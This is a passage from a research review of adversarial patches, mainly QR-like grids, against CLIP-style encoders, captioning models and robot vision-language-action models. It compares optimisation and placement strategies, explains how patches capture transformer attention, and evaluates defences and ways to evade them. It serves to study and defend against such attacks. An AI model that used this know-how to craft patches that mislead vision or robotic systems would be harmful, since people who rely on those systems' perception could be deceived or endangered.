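| InfraPatch | Every pixel of one grey square | 340 gradient steps | 95.15% | 86.00% | 100% |

One gradient step on a 50 by 50 patch gives the software 2,500 numbers, while one evaluation gives it only one, so the search budgets are less similar than they look. The older patterns are also much less varied. HCB's on-off grid has only 512 arrangements, not counting its positions, and all its active cells have the same shade.

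Hu, Lu and colleagues warn that, because the budgets differ, their comparison tests each combination of pattern and optimiser as a whole and does not isolate the effect of the geometry. They later write that the design does isolate whether the older geometries work for this new kind of target. The warning is sounder, because none of the older geometries was optimised with gradients.

The older patterns still did slightly better than unoptimised grey patches, which scored 0%, so their searches achieved something.

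In another experiment, more useful for the question of structure, they removed the total-variation penalty and kept everything else the same. Success on CLIP fell from 157 images to 156, and on BLIP-2 from 258 to 246 out of 300. With full gradients and a separate patch for each image, a mild preference for smoothness therefore made almost no difference on CLIP and a small one on BLIP-2. Woo and Lee had found a much larger benefit on a car detector, but the weight of their penalty is not comparable.

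Comparing the two gradient attacks on EVA-CLIP, the encoder that resisted InfraQR best, gives no hint that a grid with anchors has an advantage over free pixels, but it can't show that free pixels are better. InfraQR's grid left EVA-CLIP with an accuracy of 62.40%, while InfraPatch's free pixels made it report a giraffe on 92.78% of eligible images. However, InfraPatch covered 1.8 times as much of the image, could go anywhere in it, and used a different loss. Its EVA-CLIP model had also labelled only 180 of the 300 images correctly before the attack, which suggests that many of its correct answers were easier to change.

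### How much position matters

Without its location search, InfraPatch still succeeded on 88.48% of eligible images with CLIP, averaged over three random seeds, so position explains very little of the gap between InfraPatch and the older patterns. But removing the search lowered the success rate by almost seven points, which is more than InfraQR's lead over the best older pattern in any of its caption tests. Studies that compare similar attacks therefore have to control for position.

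The effect can be larger when the pattern itself is fixed. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) introduced PatchMap, which records the results of pasting ready-made patches at thousands of positions in ImageNet photographs. They also compared three simple rules for placing a 50-pixel patch on images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The same patch succeeded on 32% of images with the best of four preset positions near the centre, 39% at random positions, and 46% where another network most confidently detected an object.

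The rate rose to 84% when the patch was placed at the best position for each image. A version 10 pixels wide, covering only 0.2% of the image, succeeded in at least one position on 69% of images. These figures are less impressive than they look because the attacker gets thousands of attempts per image, and a plain square might also succeed at some of those positions. The sample may also be small. Testing ten patches in three sizes at every position on 50,000 images would take billions of runs, but Kimhi and colleagues report roughly 110 million, enough for only a few hundred images.

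PatchMap's first version uses only a convolutional network. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant here because it tests vision-language models. The attack divides an image into 49 regions, blacks out each one in turn, and records how much the model's text changes. It then perturbs up to four regions, starting with the most sensitive. The blackout step resembles InfraQR's grey-square test, except that it measures changes in the final text.

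Ai and colleagues scored the attack by how similar the output was to a target text, with 1 being a perfect match. For BLIP-2 on a classification task, the score was 0.409 without an attack, 0.714 when regions were attacked in random order, and 0.862 when the most sensitive regions were attacked first. Random positions gave about two thirds of the total gain, and choosing the positions gave the rest. Blacking out regions without optimising their contents barely moved the output towards the target. If InfraQR's grey-square test works as well as this method of choosing positions, it makes the attack meaningfully stronger, but it would do the same for any pattern at the same position.

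### How a patch can capture attention

Transformers give position a further role, because a few tokens can influence all the others. In self-attention, each token produces three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query of token i with the key of token j to get a score sᵢⱼ, and turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j for token i = exp(sᵢⱼ) / sum over all tokens k of exp(sᵢₖ)

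Token i then receives the average of all the values, using these weights. If 256 tokens all have a score of 0, each gets a weight of about 0.4%. If one token's score rises to 6, its weight becomes 61%, and at 10 it becomes 99%, which leaves about 1% for the other 255 tokens combined.

In trained vision transformers, the queries often lie close together and far from the keys, so an attacker who moves one key towards the group of queries raises its score for nearly all of them at once. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) exploited this in *Give Me Your Attention*. With patches covering 0.5% of the image, about the area of one 16-by-16-pixel token, they reduced the accuracy of some vision transformers on ImageNet to as low as 0%.

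Lovisotto and colleagues also found that ordinary gradient attacks exploit this weakness poorly. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change in the score hardly alters it, so the gradient through the weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. An ordinary attack therefore mostly changes the information the patch's tokens pass on, and barely changes how much of it other tokens take in. They solved this by optimizing the patch to increase the scores directly, before the network turns them into weights.

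Each pixel in those patches could take any colour, so a patch can capture attention without a grid or anchors. InfraQR's loss doesn't reward capturing attention, and the paper reports no attention measurements, so the attack may work mainly through the value vectors.

Later studies link optimised patterns to attention in other systems. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) examines OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Random perturbations left its attention largely stable, while an optimised patch drew the first layer's attention to itself and away from the robot arm and the objects. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) explicitly optimises for this effect, using a loss that rewards extra attention on the patch and penalises it elsewhere. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream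 Tasks* (2025) describes noise that makes CLIP and other vision transformers focus on irrelevant parts of an image, which harms several tasks at once. These results support attention capture as a general effect of optimisation, but they give no reason to think that QR-like corners are especially good at it.

A patch's exact position also determines how many tokens it covers completely, because it changes how the patch lines up with the token squares. With 14-pixel tokens, a 37-pixel patch like InfraQR's can cover between one and four whole tokens, and InfraPatch's 50-pixel square can cover between four and nine. Moving a patch by a few pixels can therefore give the attacker full control of more tokens, even if the pattern and the background stay the same.

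The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that vision transformers often direct a lot of attention to uninformative areas such as plain backgrounds, which act as "sinks" for attention not needed elsewhere. Photographs often have plain background at their edges, so a patch placed there might cover a sink and disturb the whole network, whatever the patch's pattern. Nobody has tested this with InfraQR, but it is another reason to compare patterns only at identical positions.

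### The experiment that would settle the matter

*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) used a patch in the view of a robot's wrist camera to attack models that compute the robot's movements in a series of small steps. Tae and Lee changed only which steps the loss targeted and kept the other settings fixed, including the patch's size, position and optimisation budget. Targeting just the first step made 99.8% of tasks fail, compared with 77.5% for targeting the first three. Because the choice of loss alone changed the failure rate by 22 percentage points, a test of how a pattern's structure affects an attack has to use the same loss for every pattern.

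For QR-like patterns, the test could use a patch 42 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, covering 3.5% of it. That width divides evenly into 21 cells of two pixels and into three tokens of 14 pixels, so uneven cells and partly covered tokens wouldn't affect the result. Every version would use the same images, encoders, position, loss and number of gradient steps.

| Version | Free values | What it would test |
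|---|---|---|
| Free pixels | 1,764 | The baseline |
| Free pixels with a binary penalty | 1,764 | The penalty without a grid |
| Grid | 441 | Grouping pixels into cells |
| Grid with a binary penalty | 441 | Pushing cells towards black or white |
| Grid with the penalty and anchors | 294 | The corner squares |
| As above, with each anchor's cells shuffled before optimisation | 294 | The QR layout, as opposed to any fixed cells |
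| A finished grid with its cells shuffled | None | The arrangement, as opposed to the mix of black and white |

The pattern's position should be random for each image and aligned with the token squares, because a position chosen by testing a grey square or by a short trial run might favour one version over another. Testing a plain grey square, a random grid and a genuine QR code in the same positions would show how much disruption occurs without optimisation.

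The researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each version, because a cell changes four pixels at once and the best rate for a grid may be too low or too high for free pixels. Each version should get the same number of tuning trials, on images the researchers do not use later. The loss should keep rewarding progress after the label changes, and the software should keep running after the first success. A targeted goal, or an encoder that is harder to fool than OpenAI CLIP, would leave more room for differences between the versions.

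The researchers would score each pattern after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, before and after rounding it to pure black and white, and on encoders and captioning models not used in the optimisation. Before rounding, free pixels should match or beat the grid on the original encoder if the search runs long enough, because they can copy any grid, so the other scores are more informative. If the grid leads after 10 steps but trails after 1,000, its advantage is that it is easier to search. If it trails on the original encoder but leads on the unused ones, the restriction helps the attack transfer. If the version with anchors never scores better than the plain grid, the corner squares make the patch look like a QR code without strengthening the attack.

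Because every version attacks the same images, the researchers can count the images on which two versions disagree. Suppose the grid succeeds where free pixels fail on 30 images, and the reverse happens on 10. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. A split of 12 to 8 would be very weak evidence of a difference. Repeating the test with several random seeds would show whether the result depends on a favorable starting point.

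The computation required would be modest. Six of the versions need optimisation, so running 1,000 steps per image on 300 images for each version would take 1.8 million gradient steps per encoder and seed. InfraQR's main test allowed up to 300,000 per encoder, a sixth as many.

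## Detecting and resisting structured patches

Nobody appears to have published a test of any defence on InfraQR. The closest evidence comes from tests on two related patterns, the thermal "QR code" garment and the curved-grid patch, and from general patch defences. A sharp black and white grid makes some of these defences easier and others harder, but it doesn't affect those with a mathematical guarantee.

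### Smoothing the image

The simplest defence alters the image before the model receives it. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours removes fine detail, which should weaken InfraQR because its cells are at most two pixels wide. For example, if a row of two-pixel stripes alternates between brightness 0 and 1, averaging each pixel with the two beside it changes the values to 1/3 and 2/3, so the contrast falls from 1 to 1/3. With stripes six pixels wide, four of every six pixels keep their exact value. Smoothing should therefore weaken patterns with large cells much less, and those patterns are also the most likely to work in front of a camera.

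A median filter, which gives each pixel the middle value of its neighbourhood, has a less consistent effect. A 3 by 3 filter deletes a lone white cell of 2 by 2 pixels, because only four of the nine pixels in the neighbourhood of each cell pixel are white, but it leaves a long white stripe of the same width intact.

In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu and colleagues tested five defences on image files containing their thermal pattern. The defences were smoothing, rebuilding the image with less total variation, adversarial training (retraining the model on attacked images), and combinations of these. The best raised the detector's average precision from 12.3% to 36.8%, recovering 24.5 of the 87.7 points lost to the attack. The remaining loss of 63.2 points is still larger than the 57.9 points that a random "QR code" removed with no defence. The main paper mentions no attempt to re-optimise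 the pattern against the defences, so an attacker who knew about them might do better still.

### Searching for the patch

Software can also look for the patch and remove only that region. The density of edges is an obvious clue. If all of InfraQR's free cells ended up black or white at random, about a quarter of the neighbouring pixel pairs inside the patch would have one black pixel and one white. Few natural surfaces have edges that dense, especially in infrared images, which have little texture.

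Entropy, a measure of unpredictability, is a less dependable clue. For the brightness values in a region, it is:

entropy = − sum over brightness levels of (share of pixels × log₂ of that share)

A grid split evenly between black and white has a pixel-value entropy of 1 bit. An area of sky with 16 equally common greys has 4 bits, and noise that uses all 256 greys equally has 8. A detector that looks for high entropy would therefore miss the grid and might flag the sky. It would do better to measure how hard each pixel is to predict from its neighbours, because brightness changes gradually in the sky but abruptly in the grid.

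In *We Can Always Catch You*, Liang, Li and Huang (2021) used the model's response, rather than the patch's appearance, to find patches. They applied Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that contribute most to a class score. In patches designed to hide people from a YOLO detector, many pixels contributed strongly to the "person" score, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Their defence turned the highest-scoring 15% of pixels grey. YOLO without the defence found the person in all 50 ordinary test images but in none of the 50 with a patch. When the defence was added, YOLO missed only four people, all in images with a patch.

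Liang and colleagues then produced patches without this telltale sign, which got past the filter. Their second defence looks for cases where the detector finds a person in a small part of the image but loses them once that part grows to include enough of the patch. This caught both the old and the new patches. However, they had designed the new patches to beat the first defence, so the patches were not an adaptive test of the second.

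### Repairing the image or retraining the model

Hu, Dong and colleagues tested image repair and adversarial training as defences against their curved-grid patch. Image repair is meant to restore the area under the patch. Adversarial training continues the model's training on patched images with their correct labels.

| Defence | Attacker's patch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 94.33% |
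| Repair, patch location unknown | Original | 45.33% |
| Repair, patch location known | Original | 24.67% |
| Adversarial training | Original | 15.33% |
| Adversarial training | Re-optimised against the retrained model | 78.00% |

Adversarial training was the best defence against the original patch, cutting its success rate by 79 points. When the researchers optimised a new patch against the retrained model, the reduction was only 16 points. They did not optimise a new patch against image repair, so the results for that defence may be too optimistic.

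The model may also have learned to associate the original curved grid with the label "person" rather than to ignore it, because all the patched training images showed people. Testing the model on patched images of dogs or cars would have helped to distinguish between these two possibilities.

Knowing the patch's location made repair much more effective, but about a quarter of the images were still mislabeled. The repair may have caused some of these errors, because the patch covered part of the person and the software had to fill in what was underneath. Repairing the same area in images without a patch would have provided a baseline for these errors.

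A grid of 294 cells, each black or white, has few free values but still allows more than 10⁸⁸ patterns. A model cannot memorise them all during adversarial training, so it has to learn to ignore the whole family.

### Masking and comparing the answers

Another approach covers part of the image with a blank square, runs the model, and repeats this with the square in other positions. When the square hides the entire patch, nothing the attacker added reaches the model, so the patch's appearance no longer matters. However, the defender doesn't know which position hid the patch.

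*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) slides a grey square across the image one pixel at a time. The square is two pixels wider than the largest expected patch, so it normally covers the whole patch at all nine positions in some 3 by 3 block. The basic version raises an alarm if the classifier gives one label throughout one 3 by 3 block of positions and a different label throughout another.

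This method would be slow against InfraQR because a 39-pixel square has 186 × 186 = 34,596 positions in a 224-pixel image, and each needs a separate run of the model. Border patches are also difficult because, if the squares must stay inside the image, only one position hides a patch in the corner, not nine. The method only detects attacks, so an attacker can still stop the system from giving an answer by setting off the alarm.

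Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use fewer and larger masks, and try to recover the correct label. For an image n pixels wide, an expected patch width of p, and k mask positions in each direction:

step = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

mask width = p + step − 1

For InfraQR's 37-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, with six mask positions in each direction, the step is 188 / 6, rounded up to 32 pixels, and the mask is 68 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 32, 64, 96, 128 and 156 in each direction, with a shorter last step so that the mask fits inside the image. Each of the 6 × 6 = 36 masks covers about 9% of the image.

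Suppose the image shows a dog, and a patch on the top border makes the model output "cat". The patch occupies columns 47 to 83 and rows 0 to 36. The mask covering columns 32 to 99 and rows 0 to 67 hides the whole patch. The model then outputs "dog", as long as it can classify the dog correctly without that part of the image. The other 35 masks leave at least part of the patch visible, so the model may still output "cat".

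A defender certain that the patch touched the border could skip the 16 inner positions and use only the 20 outer ones. But an attacker could then defeat the defence by moving the patch inwards.

One round of masking isn't enough to identify the right answer. In this example, a majority vote would choose "cat". Always trusting the minority would fail too, because in an unpatched image one mask might hide the dog's head and make the model answer "fox". PatchCleanser therefore tests each mask that gave a minority answer by adding a second mask, trying every mask in the set in turn. If the first mask hid the patch, all the new answers should be "dog", and PatchCleanser accepts that label. If the patch is still visible and the minority answer was "fox", at least one second mask will hide the patch and change the answer to "dog", so PatchCleanser rejects "fox" because the answers disagree. If it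 rejects every minority answer, it returns the majority one.

Xiang and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the correct label whenever the model correctly labels the clean image under every pair of masks. The proof holds even if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the defence. With 36 mask positions, each image has 666 masked versions to check, counting single masks and pairs. The check uses only clean images, so researchers could find out which of InfraQR's 300 test images are protected without making any patches. That would take 199,800 runs per encoder, which could be fewer than optimising the patches would take.

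### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee depends on the defender's estimate of the patch's size. If the patch is 38 pixels wide and starts at column 31, it ends at column 68. The first mask ends at column 67 and the second starts at column 32, so neither hides the whole patch. The proof then no longer applies, though one exposed column might do no harm. InfraQR's larger version is 56 pixels wide. Guarding against it with 36 mask positions requires masks 84 pixels wide, each covering 14% of the image, and the model must give the right label with two of them in place. A second patch elsewhere would also break the guarantee unless the defender had planned for it.

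The guarantee does not depend on the patch's content, because a mask that covers the patch hides a grid, unconstrained pixels or a genuine QR code equally well.

Researchers report the results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which the guarantee holds. With a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image, and an accuracy of 83.9% on unpatched images. The models were trained on images with blank squares, so a CLIP encoder without that training might do worse.

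*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, uses only one round of masking. It places the masks so that any possible patch is hidden by several of them, six in the main test. If the answers for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, it returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority answer. Against patches covering 3% of the image, slightly more than InfraQR's, *CertMask* reports a certified accuracy of 74.0%, compared with 59.0% for PatchCleanser.

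Lyu and colleagues prove in the extended version that enough masks will hide the patch, but not that this voting rule picks the right label. Suppose six masks hide the patch completely and the model answers "dog" each time. If a seventh mask hides most of the patch and the model again answers "dog", that label appears seven times instead of six. The software then falls back on the majority answer, which may be the attacker's "cat". Xiang and colleagues used a second round because an attacker can manipulate the answers on images where the patch is still partly visible. The 74.0% is therefore a weaker guarantee than PatchCleanser's 59.0%.

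A single round of masking is not always faster either. The formula in *CertMask* gives 36 × 24 = 864 mask positions, each needing one model run, to cover every possible 37-pixel patch six times with 56-pixel masks. PatchCleanser uses larger masks and needs only 36 runs when all the first-round predictions agree.

Both methods were built for labels. A captioning model may describe a masked image correctly in different words each time, so the software would also need a reliable way to decide whether two captions agree.

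### Changing the model's internal features

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) defend models that control robots by changing the models' internal numbers rather than the input image. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down these numbers into features, most of which are inactive at any moment. One feature became active when an adversarial patch was in view. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects a patch from the model's internal numbers. When the probe detects one, the software partly suppresses the feature.

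Horiba and colleagues' defence helped most against an optimised patch when the patch appeared ten times during each task, for ten frames at a time. The robot's success rate in simulation rose from 26.0% to 32.4% over 500 attempts. The gains in the other three main tests were between 1.0 and 2.4 points, small enough to be due to chance. The defence did not help when the patch was always visible, as a sticker on a table might be, and one model's success rate fell from 12.4% to 9.0%. The researchers did not test patches optimised to avoid the probe.

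The probe also flagged every frame that contained a patch of random noise, but only 5.74% of those with a plain white patch and 2.17% of those with a plain black one, so it may respond to busy texture in general. If so, a QR code on a parcel could trigger it. Such a false alarm could reduce the robot's performance, because suppressing the feature all the time cut the same robot model's success rate from 54.4% to 35.2% when there was no attack.

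### Harmless codes and failed scans

Parcels, tickets and posters often carry QR codes, and packaging is full of barcodes and small, high-contrast print. A genuine QR code has the same corner squares as InfraQR's patch and about as many edges, so a detector that looks for dense edges cannot reliably tell them apart.

Even a sensitive detector would produce mostly false alarms when harmless codes are far more common than adversarial grids. Suppose 500 of 10,000 images contain harmless codes and five contain an adversarial grid, and the detector flags 95% of both. It would raise about 475 false alarms and catch about five attacks, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Thermal cameras should have less of this problem because printed ink barely shows up in their images, so a crisp grid in a thermal image is much more suspicious than one in an ordinary photograph.

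As a second check, the software can mask the flagged code and run the model again. If the prediction stays the same, the code probably wasn't responsible for it. A changed prediction is harder to interpret, because the mask may have hidden something the model needed, such as the shipping label that helped it recognise a parcel.

Trying to scan the code is a weaker check because genuine codes also fail to scan when they are blurred, distant or partly covered, as many did in the barcode-reader test by Salman and colleagues.

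Suppose one in 1,000 QR-like patterns is adversarial, adversarial patterns never scan, and 40% of genuine codes fail to scan. Among 1,000 patterns, one failure comes from an attack and about 400 come from genuine codes. A failed scan therefore raises the probability of an attack only from 0.1% to about 0.25%. If a scanner at close range failed on 2% of genuine codes, the probability would rise to nearly 5%, which might justify further checks.

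A successful scan doesn't prove that a code is harmless either, as the scannable patches by Chindaudom and colleagues show.
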